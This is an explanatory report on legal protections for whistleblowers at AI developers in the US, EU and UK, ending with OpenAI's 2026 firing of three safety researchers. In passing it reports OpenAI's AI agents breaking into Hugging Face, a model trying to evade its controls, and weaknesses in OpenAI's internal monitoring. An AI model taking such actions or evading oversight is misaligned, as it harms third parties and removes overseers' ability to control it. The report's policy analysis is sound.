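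The older law does not protect contractors, and it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. The product manager, who is not a covered employee under the newer act, therefore has no protection under either law for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. The newer act does protect covered employees who report such a risk.

### New York's broader approach

New York protects these reports in every industry. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers workers who report an activity that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. The law also covers independent contractors and former employees, and a danger to one person can be enough. An employee in New York who reported the medical chatbot would have a good claim to protection, while her colleague in San Francisco would have to identify a law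 that the chatbot broke.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can go straight to the Attorney General. Under New York's law, before going to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem, except in cases such as imminent danger.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version included separate protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, but the state will rely on its existing law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A proposed federal law would likewise cover contractors and set no minimum number of deaths.

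### The first year of enforcement

No official figures yet show how often employees have used SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. No lawsuit or penalty under the Act's whistleblower provisions is publicly known as of early December 2026. This could mean that companies have behaved well, that employees do not trust the law, or that disputes have stayed in private arbitration.

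The state has begun to investigate AI companies' conduct more generally. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, and his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

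In November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the central allegation is that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegation is about safety, not about how OpenAI treated people who raised concerns.

The break-in shows how the two grounds for a protected report differ. If a covered employee had warned the state beforehand that OpenAI's agents might attack other companies' computers, she would have needed, for protection, reasonable cause to believe that a single attack could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If she had instead found that the tests breached OpenAI's published framework, she could have reported that without estimating the damage.

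## United States federal law and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal statute deals specifically with whistleblowers at private AI companies. An engineer who reports a danger usually has a federal claim only if she can connect it to a subject already covered by federal law. For employees of AI developers, the most useful such subject is fraud on investors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of dangerous AI even where nobody has broken a law. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

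### Sarbanes-Oxley and fraud on investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. The Act prohibits publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or any federal law against shareholder fraud. Employees can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate, so the Act protects them even if they report only within the company.

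The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not list safety among the subjects of protected disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies with AI products, but only if their disclosure involves fraud or a breach of SEC rules. An engineer who discovers a skipped safety test might qualify if the company's annual report stated that it completes such tests before every release. Her claim would be stronger if investors had reason to care about the skipped test, for example because the company's reputation for safety wins it customers.

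### Dodd-Frank and the Digital Realty ruling

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more to whistleblowers who qualify. They can sue in federal court without first complaining to the Department of Labor, have at least three years to do so, and can recover double their lost pay. The SEC can also give them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

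Dodd-Frank does not protect someone who reports only internally. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because he had not contacted the SEC. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation, and the Court held that this definition applies to the law's ban on retaliation as well as to its awards.

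Somers had a reasonable argument, because one clause of the retaliation ban protects disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, many of which are internal, and the SEC had read the law his way. The Court answered that the clause still protects an employee who reports to both her employer and the SEC, even if the employer punishes her only for the internal report. It also thought Congress mainly wanted people to bring information to the SEC.

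The ruling disadvantages employees who report concerns internally first, as most company policies encourage. If an engineer tells her manager that the company has misled investors and he dismisses her the next day, she has no Dodd-Frank claim unless she had already written to the SEC.

Dodd-Frank applies to private companies as well as public ones, since both can defraud their investors. A researcher at a private developer could use it, along with the SEC's rule against agreements that impede reports to the agency.

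### What a stock market listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies that have registered a class of shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, along with the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. By December 2026 it covered most of the leading American developers, since Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, were all listed. The main exception was OpenAI, which had no known listing.

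A listed company also makes many more statements to investors about its business and risks. An employee may discover that any of them is false, so registration expands what she can usefully report and protects her when she reports it.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous route for employees. Committee members must be independent directors, who may not take consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. No frontier developer's published policy guarantees such independent recipients for safety reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley requirement does not cover a complaint that a model failed a test for biological risk unless the failure also affects the company's books, although a board could choose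 to open the same channel to safety concerns.

Courts have generally declined to apply Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on retaliation to people who work outside the United States. The law therefore gives little protection to a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, even though Alphabet is a listed company.

### Who could report under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress with five colleagues from both parties. One of them, the Democrat Chris Coons, said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators and the public do, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), places the bill in a line of industry-specific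 whistleblower laws that includes a 1978 law for nuclear energy.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It applies to any employer engaged in commerce, with no minimum for revenue or computing power, so it would cover a hospital using AI as well as a company training a frontier model. California's frontier AI law, by comparison, protects reports of danger only when they come from staff who manage severe risks. The federal bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

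A person could report any of the following, and would need only a reasonable belief that it had occurred:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed during it
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

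The provision on security lapses would require unusually little proof from a whistleblower. An engineer who finds that an outsider could copy her company's model weights would not have to show that anyone had tried to, or what harm the theft would do.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who reports to a supervisor, a colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. She could go to any of them first. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators, and it would cover only a "lawful act" of providing information. An employee who broke the law to obtain a document might therefore lose her protection, however serious the document's contents.

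### What "substantial and specific" means

The danger standard is the most important part of the bill. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) believes it would fix a significant gap in existing law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the same standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

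Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after she told a newspaper that staff shortages were endangering the public. In 2008 the appeals court that hears such disputes named three factors for deciding whether a reported danger qualifies for whistleblower protection: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. It thought a danger that depends on speculative or improbable conditions should not qualify.

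This would protect some warnings about AI much better than others. An engineer who reports that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses has a good case, because the harm is serious and likely to happen soon. A researcher who warns that the next generation of models may escape human control has a weaker case. Many experts would disagree, but a judge might call the harm speculative, even though it would be far worse. Her best evidence would be a test in which a current model had tried to evade its controls.

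Unlike the older standard, the bill protects a report of a failure to respond to a danger, rather than a report of the danger itself. AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) want Congress to remove the phrase about failing to respond because it is undefined and could require the whistleblower to establish two things (AIWI and CARMA, 2026). If the engineer is the first person to notice the chatbot's errors, her company has not yet had a chance to respond, so a manager who fired her for raising the alarm could argue that she had no failure to report. A judge might decide that releasing the chatbot without adequate tests was itself the failure, but removing the phrase would avoid the dispute.

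### From complaint to remedy

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. She would have 90 days to do so, a deadline that comes from a 2000 aviation law whose procedure the bill adopts. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, and she has not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury.

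The bill allows a whistleblower up to six years to sue, or three from when she learned the relevant facts, but she must first go through the Department of Labor. If she notices only these longer limits, she could miss the department's three-month deadline and lose her claim.

The aviation procedure favours the employee by dividing the burden of proof in the same way as California's frontier AI law. If the department's investigators find reasonable cause to believe her, they can order the employer to reinstate her while the case continues.

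Under the bill, a whistleblower who wins must receive reinstatement with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. The Labor Department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy. The bill combines Dodd-Frank's double back pay with protection for internal reports, which Dodd-Frank did not give Somers.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
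|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies with registered shares, their subsidiaries and contractors | Any employer | Any employer engaged in commerce |
| Subject of the report | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Breaches of securities law | Federal violations involving AI, failures to respond to AI dangers, security lapses |
| Protection for a purely internal report | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where a claim starts | Department of Labor, within 180 days | Federal court | Department of Labor, apparently within 90 days |
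| Back pay | Single | Double | Double |

The bill sets no rules for a company's internal reporting channel. It does not require a hotline, a deadline for investigations or a report to the board. It protects an engineer who tells Congress about a dangerous model, but it does not require Congress or any agency to act on the report.

### Waivers, arbitration and secrecy agreements

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive or alter the rights in the bill. An employer also could not require an employee to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar rule on arbitration, but appeals courts have sent Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to private arbitrators. Under the bill, someone who had signed a general release in an exit agreement like OpenAI's of 2024 should still be able to report to the government and sue over retaliation for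 doing so.

The bill makes a secrecy clause unenforceable against a protected report but does not forbid companies to write one. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only after a person has spoken. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that broad secrecy agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know this. They want a rule like the SEC's, under which imposing such an agreement is itself an offence.

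Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity may not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. Congress could remove this doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the AI bill protects.

### People whom no developer pays

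The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for her work. This excludes academics and volunteers who test models without pay, who are some of the people best placed to find a dangerous fault. They depend on access that the developer controls, and a company that dislikes a finding can suspend the tester's account. Sayidali and colleagues note that independent researchers also risk lawsuits. They concede that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access, but a company can also use those terms as a pretext.

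Paid evaluators may not be much better protected. AIWI observes that the bill covers only employees and independent contractors. If a researcher at an evaluation firm told a regulator that a developer had hidden a test result, the bill would bar her firm from punishing her. But it does not clearly stop the developer, which does not employ her, from cancelling the firm's contract. The firm would then have a strong reason to wish she had not spoken up.

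### Equity under the bill

The bill does not mention shares, vesting or tender offers, but its ban on discrimination covers threats and applies to the terms of "employment or post-employment". A former employee could therefore argue that a company broke the law by excluding her from a tender offer because she had gone to a regulator. Cancelling her vested shares for the same reason would be an even clearer violation.

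Sayidali and colleagues are less confident. They think a court might read the text broadly enough to cover lost equity, or might treat a private company's shares as too speculative to compensate. Suppose the engineer earns $400,000 a year in salary and $600,000 a year in vesting shares. She wins her case 18 months after her dismissal, having found no other work. She has lost $600,000 in salary, which the bill doubles to $1.2 million. She has also lost $900,000 in shares. She might recover double that amount if the court counts it as back pay, the amount itself if it counts as ordinary damages, or nothing if the judge considers it speculative.

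A public listing reduces this problem at Anthropic, because a court can look up the share price on any trading day. The problem remains serious at OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the bill that names the cancellation of equity as a form of retaliation, which would settle the point about vested shares. Koch, one of the three co-authors, founded AIWI, so the proposal is not independent of AIWI, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the bill's text.

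### The defence bill

By spring 2026 the bill had gained a seventh sponsor but stalled. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, still listed the last action as the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations had written to Bill Cassidy in support of the bill. Cassidy chairs the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over it.

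In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential and often includes unrelated measures in. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the 2025 text already covered independent contractors, so the practical difference is probably small.

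It is unclear whether the amendment survived. A text of the defence bill from 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), appears to be the version the two chambers negotiated. It includes water projects, forest management and a division for "other matters", so an AI whistleblower provision would not be unusual in it.

### The Great American AI Act and its successors

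Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a rival proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft combined federal safety rules with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

The draft's whistleblower section protects only people who report a violation of federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect, since state law already protects such reports in California, where most of the relevant employees live. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another commentary, considers the same section the best-designed part of the draft because it covers the whole industry, cannot be waived and has no expiry date. These judgements are compatible because the section protects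 a wide range of people, but only when they report a violation of federal law. For a safety researcher worried about a lawful danger, that limit matters more than the broad coverage. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it might correct this.

The *FRONTIER Act*, before the U.S. Congress since July 2026, kept much of the earlier draft's approach and defined catastrophic risk with the same figures as California's law. However, it seems to have dropped the draft's whistleblower section, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

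Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more proposals appeared around the start of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three on licensing, testing and liability but does not mention whistleblowers, so it is unclear whether any of them would protect people who report a danger. A separate, less ambitious bill from Representative Ted Lieu would protect people who report AI safety risks or violations, according to *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (Office of Representative Lieu).

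The three larger bills would affect whistleblowers in any case. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, so some dangers that are lawful today would become violations. Older statutes are more likely to protect employees who report violations. The Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies, where engineers could speak to them. The other two bills rely on private verification organisations. Raising a concern with a private verifier might not count as reporting to a regulatory agency, so Congress would need to name verifiers as protected recipients.

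### Preemption and the objections to the bill

In a letter from December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other whistleblower groups backed the whistleblower bill but refused to accept it in exchange for a sweeping override of state AI laws. They argued that the override would leave employees with fewer violations to report and less reason to expect anyone to act on their reports. The bill's danger standard would still apply, since it does not depend on a violation. But the groups are right about enforcement. If California could no longer penalise a company for breaking its published safety framework, an employee might report the breach and keep her job, but see nothing come of it.

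One weakness of the bill is that its definition of a violation includes only federal law. An employee who reported a breach of California's AI law would need to show that it also involved a danger or a security lapse, or rely on state protection.

In California, industry groups raised the two main objections to stronger whistleblower laws, and both apply with more force to a broader federal bill. Companies fear for their trade secrets, and they say that researchers disagree too much about risk for a law to rest on an employee's view of it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators must weigh trade secrets against disclosure, but concludes that the federal bill protects more people than California's law while respecting employers' legitimate interests. That seems right, because the bill names only managers, colleagues with authority and public bodies as recipients.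 The risk of a leak is greatest with Congress, whose members can publicise what they learn.

The objection about disagreement is harder to dismiss, because two competent researchers can disagree about whether the same test shows a substantial danger. The reasonable-belief requirement excludes fanciful claims, but judges must still decide which fears about a new technology are reasonable, and an employer may not know the answer until after it has fired someone. An employer can avoid most of that uncertainty by not punishing people for reporting to the government.

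Indifference may be a bigger obstacle to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act than opposition. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, independent audits and respect for state laws. It left whistleblower protections out of its minimum demands and mentioned them only among other measures that deserved attention.

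### The White House Accord

The federal government has also sought voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

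It is unclear whether the Accord covers reporting channels. A safety team or an auditor counts as one only if employees may approach it in confidence and the company promises not to punish them for doing so. The January standards would be a natural place for both conditions, since Sarbanes-Oxley already treats a complaints procedure as part of how a listed company ensures that its accounts are accurate. Even then, a voluntary standard would not give dismissed employees the right to sue that the stalled bill would provide.

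## European Union and United Kingdom law

Staff of AI developers in the European Union already have several of the rights that the stalled American bill would create. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has its own, older law. It protects some reports of dangers even when no one has broken a rule, but it sets strict conditions for warning the public.

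### Internal channels in EU companies

The Directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. Every private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for them to report breaches. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an AI developer's small Dublin subsidiary might not need a channel even if its American parent employs thousands. The subsidiary's staff would still have protection if they reported a breach.

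The company must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must also name an impartial person or department to follow up on the report and stay in contact with the reporter. Within three months of the acknowledgement, that person or department must tell her what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The company must keep her identity confidential, with narrow exceptions. The deadlines would help OpenAI's European staff in particular, because its general policy sets none for AI safety concerns.

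The Directive does not define "impartial". It allows the department that receives reports to investigate them too, and it does not require a route to the board. Anthropic makes an officer who approves releases the default investigator, which would be hard to defend in a case that the Directive covers. It is less clear whether a compliance officer who works under such an executive would count as impartial. Member states decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

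An employee can report directly to a national authority without using the internal channel first. The authority must give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, and tell her the final outcome of any investigation.

### Protection against retaliation

Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work can qualify for protection, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former employees. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and companies that the reporter owns or works for. For example, if a developer cancels an evaluation firm's contract because one of the firm's researchers reported the developer, the cancellation counts as retaliation. It is unclear whether the American bill covers this case.

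The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach covered by the Directive. She can report a breach that has not happened yet but very probably will, and she can report conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose.

Under EU law, a whistleblower who sues over her dismissal has to prove only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for dismissing her. In California, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, which is difficult when the only evidence of a manager's motives is in the company's files.

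European Union law is also more permissive about documents than OpenAI's policy. A whistleblower is not liable for obtaining the information she reports unless she committed a separate crime to get it. She may disclose trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach. No employment contract, exit agreement or arbitration clause can waive these rights.

The Directive forbids retaliation that causes financial loss, so cancelling someone's vested shares because they made a report would almost certainly be unlawful, even though the Directive does not mention shares. The Directive also requires full compensation for the damage. In principle that should include unvested shares lost through a retaliatory dismissal, although national courts would have to decide what they were worth.

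How well the Directive works depends on the country. In their 2025 guide to the Directive for AI insiders, Koivula and Koch report that every member state had passed a law implementing it by July of that year. They also cite a 2024 European Commission review that found several of these laws needed improvement, including in their protection against retaliation.

### When an employee may go public

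The Directive protects a person who takes a breach to the press or the public in any of three situations:

- She has reported it to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
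- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

This comes close to the fourth principle of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and adds a deadline, which the letter lacked. Koivula and Koch describe an unanswered internal report as enough to allow public disclosure, but the Directive's wording also requires a report to an authority. An engineer who has complained only to her employer may therefore not be protected if she calls a journalist after three months without a response.

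The second situation could apply when a company is about to publish a model's weights, since it could never recall them. The engineer would still have to connect the danger to a breach of EU law.

### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The Directive originally covered a list of subjects such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection, so an employee of an AI company had to fit her concern into one of them. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

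Article 87 took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a week earlier and postponed some other parts, but did not change this date. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which keeps the same general date.

The amendments affected whistleblowers indirectly by delaying most requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a company that doesn't meet these requirements is not breaking the Act, so its employees may have no infringement to report. The delay affects staff at frontier developers less, because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

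Those rules let people in the EU report some dangerous conduct that would break no law in the United States. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come from such models' abilities. An engineer who believes that her company released a model without properly assessing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon can therefore report a possible infringement without having to estimate how many people might die. Koivula and Koch give the example of a developer that does not adequately protect such a model against cyberattacks.

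They also point out that it is unclear whether a risk qualifies if it comes only from using a model inside the company. This could be a serious gap, since developers use their strongest models internally before they release them. The Directive leaves national security to the member states, so it may offer little protection to someone worried about military uses.

It is also unclear whether all EU countries have updated their whistleblower laws to cover the AI Act. The Act applies directly across the EU, but the Directive is addressed to governments, and employees normally rely on the national laws that implement it. If a country has not updated its law, a court may have to decide whether Article 87 is enough to protect an employee against a private company.

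### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these developers urged the AI Office to create a dedicated whistleblower channel, and the office launched one that November. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a developer can submit a report and documents, anonymously and in any EU language. A secure inbox lets the person follow the report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous.

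The office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it has the power to handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but little legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that no law protected people from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. AIWI noted one exception for concerns that also involved a breach of another EU law that the Directive already covered. Since August 2026, the Directive has also covered reports made through the tool, because it protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as those who report to national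 authorities.

Employees in San Francisco can apparently also use the tool, but it may not protect their jobs. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. AIWI suggests that American insiders may qualify for protection through the SEC and advises them to consult a lawyer before contacting the AI Office.

The AI Office can do more with a report than California's Attorney General can when a danger breaks no state law. The European Union amendments of July 2026 also made it the sole enforcer of the Act for most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. In those cases, its officials can enter the developer's premises, copy records and question staff, so an employee's tip about where to look could be very useful.

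### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that mentions whistleblowers. In it, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the code lists seven examples of what indicates one. Two of them concern whistleblowing:

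- The company tells its workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy readily available to them, for example by publishing it on its website.
- The company does not retaliate in any form against a person who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, as long as the person has reasonable grounds to believe it.

The second example is broader than Article 87 because it covers information about a systemic risk even if there is no infringement. It also protects "any person" who did work for the company, which would include a contractor.

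The code lists both items as examples joined by "and/or", which is weaker than Kodama and Chen's description of them as commitments by the signatories. A company that dismissed someone for writing to the AI Office would have trouble claiming a healthy risk culture, but one that forgot an annual notice has probably not broken the code. The code also does not require companies to publish their policies, so Google and xAI could make theirs available to workers on an internal site.

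In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which includes the whistleblowing examples. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta were not on the list. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). It must still obey the AI Act, and its European staff have the same rights under the Directive as those of other companies.

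### Protected disclosures in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never had to adopt it. Its main whistleblower law is the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, which added protections to employment law. To be protected, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, environmental damage, danger to any person's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of them.

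Danger to health or safety qualifies even if nobody has broken a law or the danger is in another country, and the Act sets no minimum number of victims. An employee in London who reported that a medical chatbot was recommending dangerous doses would therefore have a good claim to protection, as she would in New York.

Under UK law, dismissing someone mainly because of a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, however short their service. Compensation is uncapped, so a tribunal could in principle include the value of lost shares, though the Act does not mention them. The Act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors, but generally not volunteers or job applicants. Unlike the Directive, it does not require companies to set up a reporting channel, appoint an impartial investigator or reply to reports.

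The Act also voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This applies to exit agreements as well as employment contracts. The lifetime bans on criticism in some Google DeepMind contracts therefore cannot prevent a protected disclosure, but the rule does not void them for other criticism.

### A researcher's report and her article

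Suppose a researcher in London finds that her company's new model can guide an untrained person through making a contagious virus, and that the safeguard against this usually fails. The company plans to release the model next month. If she tells her employer, UK law protects her as long as she reasonably believes that the release is likely to endanger people.

A UK worker can report to a regulator on an official list without telling their employer first. They must reasonably believe that the subject is within the regulator's remit and that their information is substantially true. Choosing a regulator is difficult because the list is not known to include one for advanced AI. The worker could argue for reporting to the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with some risks that a company's work creates for the public, but it lacks expertise in language models. Members of Parliament are also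 on the list, for any matter within another listed body's remit.

If she publishes the same test results in a newspaper article, she must again believe that they are substantially true. She must not be acting for personal gain, so she could lose the protection by accepting a fee. She must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, reasonably expect to be punished for doing so, or, if no suitable regulator exists, fear that her employer would hide the evidence. A tribunal must also find that it was reasonable for her to publish, given how serious the danger was, whom she told and what the company had done about any earlier report.

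If the danger is exceptionally serious, she can publish without meeting any of the three conditions about earlier reports, punishment or evidence. A model that helps people make a contagious virus might well qualify. But publication must still be reasonable, and an article that explained how to defeat the safeguard would be hard to justify. She would find out whether the tribunal agreed only after she had risked her job.

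If her article contained no test results and argued only that her company was racing ahead recklessly, she would probably have no protection. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed harms. UK law may therefore protect her if she publishes confidential results, but not if she publishes an opinion that reveals nothing secret.

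Warnings about severe but improbable dangers may also go unprotected. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted a "likely" breach of a legal obligation as one that was more probable than not. If a tribunal read "likely" danger the same way, a researcher who believed that a future model had a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control might be unable to make a protected disclosure about it.

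Her colleague in Paris, by contrast, could report that the company had failed to assess the risk of losing control, however small he thought the risk was, because the AI Act requires the assessment. The London researcher might have the same right if she worked under an EU employment contract, which Koivula and Koch say is enough even for someone based outside the EU. But neither the Directive nor the UK Act would normally protect either of them for writing an article arguing that AI companies should slow down, or that their employer should refuse a lawful military contract, if it disclosed no breach or specific danger.

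## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and the wider record of retaliation

OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that contact with outside safety experts was part of their work, and Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Their case is the most prominent test so far of a frontier developer's promise not to retaliate, and there is not enough public evidence to determine who is right.

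### The work the three were doing

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked the evaluator METR to audit the incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact and that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

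The three had already been interested in keeping AI models monitorable, meaning people can check what a model is doing and why. In July 2025 they co-wrote a paper on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the paper argued that reading this reasoning can help detect risks, but warned that the method is imperfect and may be fragile.

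Monitoring became a sensitive subject at OpenAI in 2026. On 1 September The Information published an article about security concerns over a secret technique behind the company's Astra model. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that Astra was harder to monitor, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026). METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks that summer, and METR reported vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones affecting live systems, but METR had not checked this.

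All three also spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in September. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) also quotes an 11 September post by Korbak, who lost his job less than three weeks later. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

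### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said on 1 October that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work depended on. The statement also described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

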